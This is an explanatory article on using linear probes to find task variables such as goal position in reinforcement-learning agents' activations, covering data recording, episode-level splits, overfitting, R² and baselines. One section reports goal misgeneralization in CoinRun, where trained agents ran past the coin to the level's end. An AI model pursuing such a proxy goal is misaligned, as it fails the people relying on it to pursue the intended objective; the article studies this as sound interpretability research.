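# Linear probes for finding task variables in reinforcement-learning networks, and how to read their losses

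## What a reinforcement-learning network computes, and what a probe asks of it

A linear probe is a small linear model that researchers train to predict a known quantity from the numbers a neural network computes internally, leaving the network unchanged. It helps them find out what information the network has about its input or surroundings. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns to act by trial and error, guided by rewards, the quantity is usually a fact about the environment, such as where the goal is or whether a door is open. The probe's loss on test data measures how far its predictions are from the true values, and interpreting that loss is the hardest part of using a probe.

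### An agent in a grid

In reinforcement learning, an agent chooses an action, the environment changes and returns an observation, and the agent uses the observation to update its internal state before choosing again (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*).

An example task uses a grid of 10 by 10 tiles, with rows and columns numbered from 0 to 9. At the start of each episode (one attempt at the task), the simulator puts the agent on one random tile and a goal on another. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and the episode ends when it reaches the goal or runs out of time. This is a simplified version of the tasks in Minigrid, a widely used library of grid worlds described in *Minigrid & Miniworld* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues, 2023).

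The environment state is everything the simulator must store to continue, which here is the agent's tile and the goal's tile. The observation is the part of the state that the agent receives. Suppose the agent receives its own row and column plus a code for each of the 25 tiles in a 5 by 5 window around it, 27 numbers in all. If the goal is within two rows and two columns of the agent, the observation contains it. Otherwise, the window shows only floor and perhaps the outer wall.

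After every action the environment also gives a reward, which is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for anything else. Training adjusts the agent to raise its return, the sum of the rewards still to come, each multiplied by a discount factor γ once for every step of delay. In Murphy's example γ is 0.99, so shorter routes to the goal have higher returns. A reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17.

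The agent's network has two outputs. The policy output gives a probability for each of the four moves, and the value output estimates the return the agent can expect from that point on. This design is called actor-critic, with the policy as the actor and the value estimate as the critic. For an agent that has found the goal and walks straight to it, the value at a distance of d steps is about 0.99^d. A network that estimates value well must therefore encode something closely related to distance, even though the reward does not include distance.

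Between the observation and the outputs lie hidden layers. Each layer forms many weighted sums of the numbers it receives and passes every sum through a simple nonlinear function. With one hidden layer of 128 units,

h = max(0, A·o + c),

where o is the observation and A and c hold the weights that training has set. The 128 numbers in h are the activations. They change at every step, while the weights stay put once training is over. The policy and value outputs take h as their only input, in the simplest designs through one more weighted sum each.

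This network has no memory. Its h depends only on the 27 numbers, which no longer contain the goal once it leaves the window. Murphy describes the same problem in a maze, where one view of a door can fit many places, each of which may call for a different action. A common remedy is a recurrent network, whose activations depend on both the previous activations and the new observation, h_t = f(h_{t−1}, o_t), so h_t can hold a summary of the past. The LSTM and the GRU are the two standard designs.

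An agent's memory can determine whether it can solve a task. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) trained agents to find an invisible path, with every wrong step sending the agent back to the start. Given the same bonus for exploring, a recent recurrent network, GatedDeltaNet, succeeded in 63% of episodes, the GRU in 18%, and a memoryless network in none. The GRU's result shows that a network with the capacity for memory doesn't necessarily learn to use it.

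### Visible, remembered and future variables

A task variable is a quantity of the environment or the task whose true value the researcher knows at each step. Examples are the goal's column and the agent's distance from the goal. Finding such a variable in h can mean different things, depending on how it could have got there.

A *visible* variable is one that the current observation determines. For example, the goal's column is visible whenever the goal is inside the window. Finding it in the activations is unsurprising, because the network has just received it as input. Probing for it is mostly useful for showing whether the layers have kept that information, made it easier to decode, or discarded it.

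A *remembered* variable depends on earlier observations. The goal's column becomes a remembered variable once the goal leaves the window. Success in *Memory*, a Minigrid task from the Farama Foundation, depends on a single remembered variable. The agent sees an object in a small starting room, walks down a narrow hallway to a fork with an object at each end, and has to go to the object that matches the one in the starting room.

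A network may also have to compute what it remembers. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) gave agents a stream of symbols, some of which the agents could choose, and in one task rewarded them if the number of 1s was even. Storing any one past symbol doesn't help in that task, so the network has to keep a running tally, which never appears in an observation.

A *future* variable describes what the agent will do, such as the tile it will occupy five steps from now. The label does not exist yet when the network produces its activations, so the researcher has to let the episode finish and then fill it in from the rollout, the step-by-step recording of the run. The label depends on the agent's policy as well as the grid, so two agents with different policies can have different labels even on the same tile with the same goal.

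In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for information about future moves in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 by 8 board. For every square, they recorded whether the agent would step onto it again before the episode ended and, if so, from which direction. They also recorded the direction in which the next box would leave the square. Linear probes on the agent's recurrent activations predicted both far better than linear probes on the board did, even though the agent received the whole board as input at every step.

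Researchers can probe the same activations for more than one kind of variable. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that forage for food and water in an arena of 96 by 96 tiles while seeing a window of 9 by 11. From the 512 activations at a given step, the researchers predicted the distance and direction to where the agent had been some number of steps earlier, which tests memory, or would be some number of steps later, which tests something like planning. The drone-navigation study *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) probes for a wider range of variables: the aircraft's present motion, the distances to intruding aircraft, the next action, and past and future states of the environment.

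### Why look inside at all

Reward shows that an agent succeeds but not what it keeps track of to do so, and this can stay hidden until conditions change. The best-known case is CoinRun, a platform game in which the only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), researchers trained agents on levels with the coin always at the end, and the agents learned to reach it competently. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level. During training, heading for the coin and heading for the end had earned the same reward. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) later found signs that a CoinRun agent's internal state did not represent the coin at all.

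Similarly, if the simulator always put the goal in the bottom right corner, the grid agent could collect every reward by moving down and right until it stopped, and its activations would not have to contain the goal's position.

An agent can also encode the state of the task and still act poorly. Allchin calls this a planning gap and distinguishes it from a failure to encode the state. Reward alone doesn't separate the two, since it is low in both cases. The difference matters for repairing the agent, because one that already encodes the state needs a better policy, and more memory would do little for it.

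Probing is convenient in reinforcement learning because a simulator produces the labels. To test whether a language model encodes parts of speech, a researcher needs text in which someone has marked them. In the grid, the game program already stores the goal's exact column at every step, and one extra line of code can save it with the activations. Labels for future variables take a little more bookkeeping, but they come from the same recording.

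### The linear probe

The probe itself is one line:

prediction = w·h + b.

Here h is the vector of activations at one step, w is a vector of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. For the grid agent, a probe for the goal's column has 128 weights and one constant. Fitting the probe means choosing w and b so that its predictions are as close as possible to the true columns over many recorded steps. The network's own weights stay fixed during fitting, so the agent's behavior doesn't change.

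If one hidden unit rose steadily with the goal's column, the probe could put all its weight on that unit. More often, the information is probably spread over many units, and w combines their activations. For a variable with categories, such as the direction of the next move, the probe has one set of weights per category and predicts the category with the highest sum. The probe is limited to weighted sums because a more powerful model might work out the goal's column from partial information in h, and its success would then partly reflect its own computation. A weighted sum can do much less of that. In the simplest designs, the agent's own output layers also read h through weighted sums.

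The name "probe" comes from research on image recognition. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, attached a linear classifier of the form softmax(Wh + b) to successive layers of a network and trained each one to predict what the picture showed (softmax turns the sums into probabilities). They compared the probes to thermometers because both take readings at many points without affecting what they measure. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the probes' error rate fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block, with almost no increases along the way. Later layers cannot contain more information about a picture than the picture itself, but they arrange it so that a linear classifier can use it more easily. A linear probe therefore measures how easily a weighted sum can pick out a quantity, a narrower question than whether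 the information is present.

The idea of probing is slightly older than the name. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) traces it in language research to two 2015 studies, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues. They trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a language model. Within a year or two, researchers were also probing whole sentences and translation systems. Allchin recounts that researchers later found that a network trained only to predict the next move in Othello encodes the state of the board in a form a linear probe can read, and that others found parallels in chess. Those networks learned from records of play, without rewards.

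By the time of Bush and colleagues' Sokoban study, researchers were using linear probes on agents that learn from reward. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) applied them to related systems, reading object positions and scores from two networks that simulate the Atari games Breakout and Pong. It found that probes with hidden layers did only marginally better.

### A number in need of a comparison

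The loss alone isn't enough to judge whether a probe is good. Suppose the probe for the goal's column has a mean squared error of 4, a typical miss of about two columns. If the simulator only placed goals in columns 4 and 5, someone who had never looked at the network could get an error of 0.25 by always guessing 4.5, so 4 would be very bad. If goals can appear in any column, 4 may be respectable. Belinkov makes the same point about classifiers with an invented score of 87.8, asking whether it is high or low and what to compare it with.

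Researchers can compare a probe's performance with several baselines, such as a constant guess at the average, the same network before training, or the raw observation. Simmons-Edler and colleagues compared their errors with a baseline built from the agent's average displacement, while Bush and colleagues used probes on the raw board. The drone study rescales every target to a common spread before scoring, so that guessing the average scores roughly 0 and a perfect probe scores 1. How well a probe appears to do on the same activations could depend on which baseline is used.

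## How a linear probe is trained on an agent's activations

A probe's loss depends partly on how the researcher recorded and split the data, so it can mislead even before anyone compares it with a baseline. Fitting the probe takes seconds. Most mistakes come from building the table of activations and labels or choosing which rows to keep for the test.

### Building the table

The researcher first chooses the variable and its coordinates. The goal's position in the grid is two numbers, so it needs two probes, one for the column and one for the row. A weighted sum can fit some coordinates better than others. An angle, for example, jumps from 359° to 0° in the middle of a smooth turn. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) probed world models, which are networks that learn to predict how an environment will change, on three simple physical control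 tasks. To avoid the jump, it used separate probes for the cosine and the sine and converted their outputs back to an angle.

The variable also has to vary, because one that almost always has the same value is easy to predict without any activations. In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) took their labels from the 128 bytes of memory in which each of 22 Atari games stores facts such as the player's position. They dropped every variable whose entropy, a measure of unpredictability, was below 0.6.

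Then the agent plays, and the code writes one row per step with the activations, the label, the episode number and the step number. The activations and the label must come from the same moment. The network computes h_t from the observation o_t, and then the simulator carries out the action. If the code reads the label after the simulator has done this, it pairs h_t with the state at t+1. The label for the agent's column is then off by one whenever the agent moves sideways. The goal doesn't move during an episode, so the label for its column is correct until the last step, when a simulator that resets itself supplies the next episode's goal. Checking the labels for one variable can therefore miss a timing error that affects another.

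Some researchers save only the inputs and compute the activations later. If the network is recurrent, they have to replay each episode in order from its first step to rebuild the hidden state h_t.

A linear probe can be trained on the activations of any layer, and the choice of layer can decide the result. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) shows this in a six-layer network trained on recordings of goal-directed behavior. Linear probes could find the current subgoal deep in the network, but did worse close to the output once training had passed 100,000 steps, perhaps because the last layer only has to predict the next move. In one decoder layer of the game simulators that Zhang studied, a linear probe for the ball's position did worse than guessing the average, but a probe with hidden layers predicted it well.

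Researchers often probe several layers. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) probes layers 10, 20, 30 and 40 of a 40-layer language-model agent. Reporting whichever layer scores best on the test data makes the result look better than it is, because the best of several noisy scores is partly luck. In *MotionMEM*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) probed a robot-control network for the next move and chose the layer using only the training episodes.

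In a convolutional network, which processes an image or board as a grid, the researcher also chooses which positions the probe reads. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) uses one kind of probe that reads the 192 activations at a single square, with the same weights for all 100 squares, and another that reads 6,400 activations from a whole layer. The single-square probe can only find information stored at that square, while the whole-layer probe can combine information from anywhere in the layer but has 33 times as many weights to fit.

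Researchers also choose which time steps to use. Taufeeque's team left out the first five steps of every episode because the agent's plan was still forming. For one of their models, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider joined the activations from three consecutive steps into one long vector, since that model's state covers a short stretch of video. A linear probe on several steps can score well on a variable that no single step's activations contain, such as velocity, which it can compute by subtracting one position from the next.

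### Fitting the weights

Before fitting, the researcher usually standardizes each unit by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Both numbers should come from the training rows only, and units that never change must be removed because their standard deviation is zero. Standardizing does not change the predictions of plain least squares, but it matters when the fit penalizes large weights, because a unit with small activations needs a larger weight to have the same effect as a unit with large ones.

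Let H be the table of standardized activations, with one row per training step and one column per unit, and let y be the list of labels with their mean subtracted. Least squares chooses the weights w that minimize

‖y − Hw‖² = Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·hᵢ)²,

and the constant b is the mean label. Ridge regression adds a penalty, whose strength λ the researcher sets:

‖y − Hw‖² + λ‖w‖².

At the minimum the derivative with respect to w is zero, so −2Hᵀ(y − Hw) + 2λw = 0. Solving for w gives

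w = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹Hᵀy,

where I is the identity matrix. Setting λ to 0 gives back least squares, provided that HᵀH has an inverse. It has none if there are fewer steps than units, or if two units always carry the same value. Any λ above 0 removes this problem.

For a variable with categories, the standard choice is logistic regression, which applies softmax to the weighted sums:

P(c | h) = exp(w_c·h + b_c) / Σₖ exp(wₖ·h + bₖ).

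Training minimizes −Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | hᵢ), usually with an added penalty λ Σ_c ‖w_c‖². This objective has no closed-form solution, but it is convex, so a standard optimizer finds the best weights. *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2022) used logistic regression to predict whether a game frame brings a reward. Fu and colleagues instead fitted one ridge regression per class, with a target of 1 for that class and 0 for the rest, and chose the class with the largest output.

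A probe can predict a position by classification or by regression. Anand and colleagues used classification, with 256 classes for each variable, one for every value a byte can take. Classification counts an error of one pixel the same as an error of a hundred, while squared error penalizes the larger error more.

Only w and b should change during the fit. If the researcher attaches the probe to the running network, standard deep-learning software will also compute gradients for the network's own weights, and an optimizer that includes those weights will train the network to encode the variable. A low loss would then show what the network can learn from the labels, not what it had already learned from reward. Anand and colleagues deliberately trained the whole network on the labels to get an upper bound. Their mean F1 score, a measure of classification quality with a maximum of 1, was 0.82,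 compared with 0.68 for the best frozen network. Saving the activations to disk before fitting the probe prevents the network from being trained by accident.

### Near-copies in the test set

A test set should measure how well the probe does on data it has not seen. In reinforcement learning, holding back a random 20% of the recorded steps usually fails to do this, because the agent moves one tile at a time and its activations barely change from one step to the next. With this split, 96% of test steps have an immediate neighbor in the training set, because both neighbors land in the test set only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time.

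*On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) describes the same fallacy in video, where a random split by frame produced test accuracy close to 100%. Woo (2026), in *The frame-level leakage trap*, measured the effect for networks that separate an image into surface color and shading. Splitting by frame improved the test score by 1.6 to 2.0 decibels compared with holding out whole scenes, which is equivalent to cutting the squared error by about a third. With longer training, the gap passed 10 decibels, a tenfold difference in squared error. These networks are far larger than a linear probe and can memorize more, so the figures are a better guide to the direction of the effect on a probe than to its likely size.

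A linear probe is most likely to memorize episodes when the variable stays fixed within each one. Suppose a researcher records 25 episodes of 20 steps in the grid and probes for the goal's column. The table has 500 rows but only 25 separate goals. If the activations also contain something that differs between episodes and changes slowly within them, the probe can use it to identify the episode and look up the goal. The probe has 129 adjustable numbers to match 25 values. Under a random split, the test steps come from the same 25 episodes as the training steps, so the lookup works on them but fails on new episodes.

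The remedy is to put all the steps of an episode in either the training set or the test set. Allchin trained on 70% of episodes and tested on the rest, and Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used 80% and 20%. Anand and colleagues removed exact duplicates, which is a weaker remedy because near-copies remain.

Splitting by episode isn't enough if the agent plays the same maze many times with the goal always in the same place, because the probe can learn to identify the maze from its walls and output the goal location from training. The researcher then has to hold out whole mazes. *Disentangling Task Difficulty* applies the same rule to language-model agents. It trains probes to predict whether a run will succeed, and it keeps all runs of a task in the same split. Otherwise a probe could score well by learning which tasks are hard.

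Published recipes split the data differently. Fu and colleagues divided 200 episodes into five groups and predicted each group with a probe fitted on the other four. They also fitted the standardization and the reduction of the activations to 64 dimensions on those four groups, and they chose λ by splitting the training episodes again. tdhook's *TorchRL PPO Action Probing*, a tutorial for a probing library, records 100 steps from an agent balancing a double pendulum, shuffles them and trains the probe on 80. The recorded batch already includes an episode ID for each step, so splitting by episode would be easy, though 100 steps is very little data to split.

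The shuffle probably does little harm in the tutorial itself, because the label is the agent's action. The untrained policy picks actions at random on every step, so two neighboring frames can have quite different labels. The leak would have its full effect if a reader copied the code to probe for a goal's position.

Splitting frames at random can also be harmless when the variable changes all the time and the data are plentiful. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) reports an R² of 0.998 for an agent's position from a ridge probe trained on 80% of 4,000 randomly drawn frames. (R² is 0 for guessing the mean and 1 for perfect predictions.) Recognizing the episode would not help the probe much, because the agent keeps moving. Splitting by episode would have shown whether the random split inflated the score, with no extra work.

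### Fitting noise with 128 activations

Even with independent samples, a probe can appear to find a variable that the activations don't encode. For example, a researcher might use least squares on 500 samples to predict the goal's column from 128 activations that have nothing to do with it.

The 500 labels, with their mean subtracted, can vary in 499 independent directions. The probe's predictions can match the labels exactly in 128 of those directions, one for each weight. Because the labels are unrelated to the activations, they favor no direction, and on average each one contains 1/499 of their variance. The fit removes the variance in its 128 directions, so

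expected training R² = 128/499 ≈ 0.26.

On new samples the fitted weights do harm. The right value for every weight is zero, and the fitted values differ from zero only because of chance patterns in the training labels. If σ² is the variance of the variable, the fitted weights have covariance σ²(HᵀH)⁻¹. A new sample whose activations have covariance Σ then gains an average error of σ² times the trace (the sum of the diagonal) of Σ(HᵀH)⁻¹. For normally distributed activations, the average of (HᵀH)⁻¹ is Σ⁻¹/(500 − 128 − 2). The trace is therefore 128/370, or 0.35. The probe's squared error is 1.35 times that of guessing the mean, so

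expected test R² ≈ 1 − 1.35 = −0.35.

Real activations are not normally distributed, so the second figure is approximate. More data brings both figures closer to zero, and with 10,000 independent samples they would be about 0.013 and −0.013.

The tdhook tutorial unintentionally shows the effect. For pure noise, with 32 units and 80 training steps, the same formulas predict a training R² of 0.41 and a test R² of −0.70. In the layers after the first nonlinear step, the tutorial's training scores range from 0.29 to 0.48 and its test scores from −0.2 to −3.1. The test scores vary widely because there are only 20 test steps. tdhook attributes the poor scores to the network's random weights, but a lack of information explains only scores near 0. Overfitting explains how far the scores fall below that. The output layers, where the probe has only one or two numbers to weight, have test scores of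 0.12 and 0.04, which supports this explanation.

Correlated steps make overfitting worse, because 500 of them contain less information than 500 independent samples. Suppose correlations fade by a constant factor per step, and let r be the correlation between consecutive values of an activation and s the correlation between consecutive values of the label. Over n steps, chance correlations between the activation and the label are then about as large as with n(1 − rs)/(1 + rs) independent samples. If r and s are both 0.9, 500 steps are equivalent to about 52 independent samples. This is fewer than the number of weights, so the training R² on unrelated activations could come close to 1.

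Neuroscientists have encountered this problem in recordings from animals. *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* shows that when neural activity drifts slowly, a correlation must be well above the textbook threshold to be significant. The paper proposes checking whether a neuron's activity matches the action values from its own session better than those from other sessions. *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* applied corrections of this kind to recordings from rats and found that the apparent signals shrank substantially but remained in most of the brain areas tested.

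Keeping only some of the steps reduces the repetition but doesn't add information. Fu and colleagues kept every eighth step in one of their tests. For a variable fixed within an episode, the number of episodes is a better guide to sample size than the number of rows. Fu and colleagues also weighted each episode equally and computed their error bars by resampling whole episodes.

Ridge regression reduces overfitting by shrinking the weights toward zero, which is their correct value when the variable is not in the activations. In that case, with 500 independent samples and 128 standardized, uncorrelated activations, λ = 500 would raise the expected test R² from −0.35 to about −0.06, and a much larger λ would bring it close to 0. A strongly negative test R² from unpenalized least squares is therefore often a sign of too little data, and the researcher should add a penalty before concluding anything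 about the network. When the variable is in the activations, too large a λ also shrinks the useful weights, so λ needs tuning.

Data can also leak when the researcher chooses the penalty λ. If λ is tuned on randomly drawn steps, those steps will be near-copies of the training data, which favors a small penalty that lets the probe memorize episodes. Taufeeque and colleagues chose their penalty on 20% of time steps, so their probes may have this problem. Fu and colleagues avoided it by choosing the penalty on held-out episodes within the training set.

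### Whose rollouts to record

The rollouts can come from the agent under study, a random agent or a script. Rollouts from the agent itself, called on-policy data, cover the situations in which it uses its activations. They are also the natural choice for variables about the future, whose labels depend on the policy.

A competent agent tends to visit few kinds of state, so a variable may hardly vary in its data or may be correlated with another. Suppose the grid agent could see the whole board and had learned to move sideways first and then up or down. On average, half of its steps would be vertical, and in all of those its own column would equal the goal's. A probe could then often predict the goal's column correctly by reading the agent's column. Similarly, *MotionJEPA* (2026) points out that in Pong a probe can estimate the bat's position from the ball's location alone, which would falsely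 suggest that the network encodes the bat. The paper uses random starting states and actions to weaken such correlations.

Allchin measured how much on-policy data can inflate a probe's score. In one task, the agent had to track the remainder when a binary number is divided by 5. On a scale where 0 is the accuracy of always guessing the most common remainder and 1 is perfect accuracy, the probe scored 0.48 on the agent's own rollouts and 0.26 on uniformly random play.

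The effect can also go the other way. Anand and colleagues recorded Atari games played by a random agent and by a trained one that took a random action 20% of the time. Their best frozen network had a mean F1 score of 0.68 on the random agent's data and 0.62 on the trained agent's. In Breakout, its score fell from 0.88 to 0.66. Always guessing the most common value also did worse on the trained agent's data. Perhaps the trained agent got further into the games and met more varied situations.

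Under random play, an agent in a large maze may never leave the area around the start. A recurrent network also receives histories that its own policy would rarely produce, so a probe's failure on this data may be weak evidence of what the network encodes when it chooses the actions itself.

A script can be designed to cover a wider range of states. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used random actions that drift smoothly, with occasional bursts of force, and a controller that keeps a cart away from the ends of its rail. They then repeated the analysis on rollouts from each model's own controller. Velocity errors were still larger for models trained on images than for models given the true state. Scores from these rollouts are harder to compare across models because each model has its own test set.

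Both kinds of data are easy to record in a simulator, and a gap between the two scores is informative. A researcher can also check directly for tied variables by training the same kind of probe to predict one task variable from the others instead of from the activations. If the agent's column alone predicts the goal's column well, the researcher cannot tell from the recordings which of the two the network encodes.

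## What a loss means against guessing the mean

The simplest predictor to compare a probe against ignores the activations and outputs the same value at every step. Its loss is the constant baseline.

### From the variance to R²

For squared error, the best constant answer is the mean. Let y be the label, μ its mean and c any fixed guess. Then

E(y − c)² = E(y − μ)² + 2(μ − c)·E(y − μ) + (μ − c)²

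= Var(y) + (μ − c)²,

because E(y − μ) is zero. The last term vanishes only when c equals μ. No constant beats the mean, and the loss of guessing the mean is the variance of the labels. Dividing the probe's loss by the variance gives the share of the error that remains, and R² is the share that the probe removes:

R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the probe) / Var(y).

In the grid, the goal's column is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 9, so its mean is 4.5 and its variance is (10² − 1)/12 = 8.25. A probe with a loss of 1.65 therefore has an R² of 1 − 1.65/8.25 = 0.80.

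Suppose the grid also has a door, and each frame is labeled 1 if the door is open and 0 if it is closed. If the door is open in 5% of frames, the label's variance is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. A door probe with a loss of 0.045 therefore has an R² of only about 0.05. Its loss is 37 times smaller than the column probe's, but the result is much worse. For a 0/1 label and a least-squares probe, R² on the training data also equals the probe's average output on the 1s minus its average output on the 0s. This probe's output averages about 0.10 when the door is open and 0.05 when it is closed, so it hardly separates the two.

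The loss also depends on the label's units. If the researcher divides the column by 9 so that it runs from 0 to 1, the column probe's loss falls from 1.65 to 0.02, which is below the door probe's loss. The column probe's R² is still 0.80.

R² can make a probe's errors seem smaller than they are, because it is calculated from squared errors. The probe's typical (root-mean-square) error is √(1 − R²) times that of guessing the mean. At an R² of 0.80 that factor is 0.45, so the column probe typically misses by 1.3 columns, compared with 2.9 for guessing the mean. An R² of 0.50 cuts the typical error by only 29%.

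The variance has to come from the recorded labels, because the variance calculated from the simulator's rules can be different. Goals near the edge of the grid are farther away on average, so episodes with such goals last longer and fill more rows of the table. The variance of the goal's column across the table's rows is therefore probably somewhat above 8.25.

### Why R² can fall below zero

On its own training data, a least-squares probe cannot do worse than the mean, because it could always set every weight to zero and b to the mean. On new data it has no such guarantee. If ŷ is the probe's prediction, then

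R² = [2·Cov(y, ŷ) − Var(ŷ) − (mean of ŷ − mean of y)²] / Var(y).

When a probe's predictions vary, they add Var(ŷ) to its loss, so the probe does better than guessing the mean only if its predictions follow the label closely enough. An overfitted probe's predictions do not. Vakalis (2026), in *Operator-on-F complements value-equivalence*, saw this in a pilot on a world model with 768 activations, where probes trained without a penalty had strongly negative R² on some variables. Vakalis then chose the penalty on held-out data and reported R² separately for each variable.

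*Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower score for ridge probes of the state in a simulated block-pushing task. The probes had an R² of about 0.90 on four working models. On a fifth, trained without the term that keeps its internal vectors spread out, R² was −6.14, so the squared error was about seven times that of guessing the mean. That model's vectors were nearly identical. Distinguishing them probably required very large weights, and the ridge penalty was too small to prevent this. A larger penalty would raise the score toward 0, so −6.14 is no stronger evidence that the state is missing than 0 would be.

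R² can be negative even when the activations track the variable perfectly. If the probe's predictions on new data have a correlation of 1 with the label but are three times as far from the mean, R² is −3. This could happen if the test episodes come from a different policy or set of levels than the training episodes. A plot of predictions against labels would show the problem.

One very low R² can pull the average across probes far below the other scores. If R² is 0.80 for the goal's column and −5 for its row, the average is −2.1, which is far from both.

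The choice of mean also matters when the test set is small. *VJEPA* (2026) measures R² against the mean of the test labels, so a constant predictor that outputs the training mean scores below zero whenever the two means differ. The effect is negligible with thousands of episodes, but with five test episodes the mean goal column is typically more than one column from 4.5, and the constant predictor can score −0.2 or lower by chance.

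If the variable never changes in the test set, its variance is zero and R² has no finite value. According to the documentation for *sklearn.metrics.r2_score*, the scikit-learn function that many researchers use, a perfect prediction in this case gets a score of 1.0 by default. If a door stays shut throughout the test episodes, a probe that always predicts 0 (shut) could therefore score 1.0.

### The same comparison for other losses

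The best constant guess depends on the loss. scikit-learn's *model evaluation* guide recommends first choosing the property of the label's distribution to predict, such as its mean, its median or a quantile.

For absolute error, the best constant guess is the median. Raising the guess by a small amount increases the error on every label below it and reduces the error on every label above it by that same amount. The two effects balance when half the labels lie on each side.

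For cross-entropy, the loss that logistic regression minimizes, the constant predictor gives the same probabilities q at every step. If the classes occur with frequencies p, its loss is

−Σ p_c log q_c = −Σ p_c log p_c + Σ p_c log(p_c/q_c).

The last sum is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. The best constant prediction therefore assigns each class a probability equal to its frequency, and its loss is the entropy of the labels. For accuracy, the best constant prediction is the most frequent class.

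| Loss or score | Best constant guess | Goal's column | Door open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | mean | 8.25 | 0.0475 |
| Absolute error | median | 2.5 | 0.05 |
| Cross-entropy (natural log) | class frequencies | 2.30 | 0.20 |
| Accuracy | most frequent class | 10% | 95% |

Weather and economic forecasters face the same problem and use what they call a skill score. *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* defines it as the gain in accuracy over a reference, as a proportion of the total gain possible. With squared error and the mean as reference, this is R². With cross-entropy it is 1 − (loss/entropy), since a perfect predictor has a loss of zero. With accuracy it is

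(acc − maj) / (1 − maj),

where acc is the probe's accuracy and maj is the accuracy of always guessing the most frequent class. A door probe with 96% accuracy scores (0.96 − 0.95)/0.05 = 0.20. Some researchers prefer an empirical reference, as Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider did when they gave each error as a percentage of the error of a probe trained on shuffled targets.

Allchin uses the rescaled accuracy but also reports the plain difference acc − maj, and the two can rank results differently. One training method produced a difference of 0.20 for tracking whether the number of 1s is even, and 0.21 for tracking a remainder after division by 3. A network trained directly on the labels reached about 0.46 on the first task and 0.60 on the second, because guessing is easier with two possible states than with three. As shares of those ceilings, the method's results are about 0.43 and 0.35, so the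 first result is better by this measure even though its plain difference is slightly smaller.

### Rare classes

When one class is rare, a probe can be useful even if it is less accurate than always guessing the common class. Suppose a door is open in 5% of frames, and a probe predicts "open" in 80% of those frames and in 5% of the rest. Its accuracy is 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 94.25%, which is below the 95% from always guessing "closed", so its rescaled accuracy is −0.15. Yet the door is open in 46% of the frames where the probe predicts "open", compared with 5% of all frames.

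Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of correct answers in each class. The probe gets (0.80 + 0.95)/2 = 0.875, and any constant guess gets 0.5 however rare the open door is. Macro F1 has a similar purpose and is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class. A class's F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the probe's reports of that class that are correct and R is the share of the class that it finds. The door probe's macro F1 is 0.78, and always guessing "closed" gets 0.49. The score for a constant guess changes with the data, so it needs to be reported with the probe's macro F1.

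The Sokoban studies involve classes much rarer than the door. One of Taufeeque and colleagues' probes marks the square of the box that the agent will move next. Only one of the 100 squares is correct, so answering "no" everywhere is right for 99% of them. Taufeeque and colleagues chose among candidate probes by F1 score. Bush and colleagues listed their additional results class by class, next to a baseline column.

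Cross-entropy is also useful for rare classes. If a probe gives the open door a probability of 0.4 in some frames and 0.01 in the others, it never predicts that the door is open, so its accuracy equals that of the constant guess. Its cross-entropy can still be well below the constant guess's 0.20.

### Memory Maze

The Memory Maze benchmark, introduced in *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* (Pasukonis, Lillicrap and Hafner, 2022), shows how much these conversions can change the reading of a table. An agent sees a randomly generated maze in first-person view. The border of the image shows a color, and the agent earns 1 point for touching the object of that color, after which the color changes. The walls and objects stay in place for the whole episode, so an agent that remembers them can walk straight to the next target. The smallest maze is 9 by 9 tiles with three objects, and the largest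 is 15 by 15 with six.

For probing, the researchers recorded 30,000 episodes of 1,000 steps for each of these two sizes and held out 1,000 episodes for testing. They used a script to move the agent to randomly chosen points, with some noise in its actions, because a trained agent's behavior might favor some models over others. They trained several world models on the images and actions, froze them, and trained probes to predict either the layout of the walls or the positions of the objects relative to the agent. Scores cover only the second half of each episode because the agent is still exploring in the first half, and no model could remember a room the agent has not seen.

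The probes were nonlinear networks with four hidden layers of 1,024 units, and they received the agent's position and direction along with the model's activations. Pasukonis and colleagues found that a linear probe did poorly on the walls of the small maze and that accuracy rose with each added layer up to four. One reason they give is that the probe has to take the agent's position into account. The wall labels use fixed map coordinates, while the images are from the agent's viewpoint. If the model stores the walls relative to the agent, the probe must use a different part of the activations for each position. A linear probe cannot do this because its position input only adds to the output and does not change how the activations are weighted.

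The researchers checked in two ways that the probe was not working out the maze by itself. Adding layers beyond four improved the probe little, and a four-layer probe on a randomly initialized world model did only marginally better than the constant baseline.

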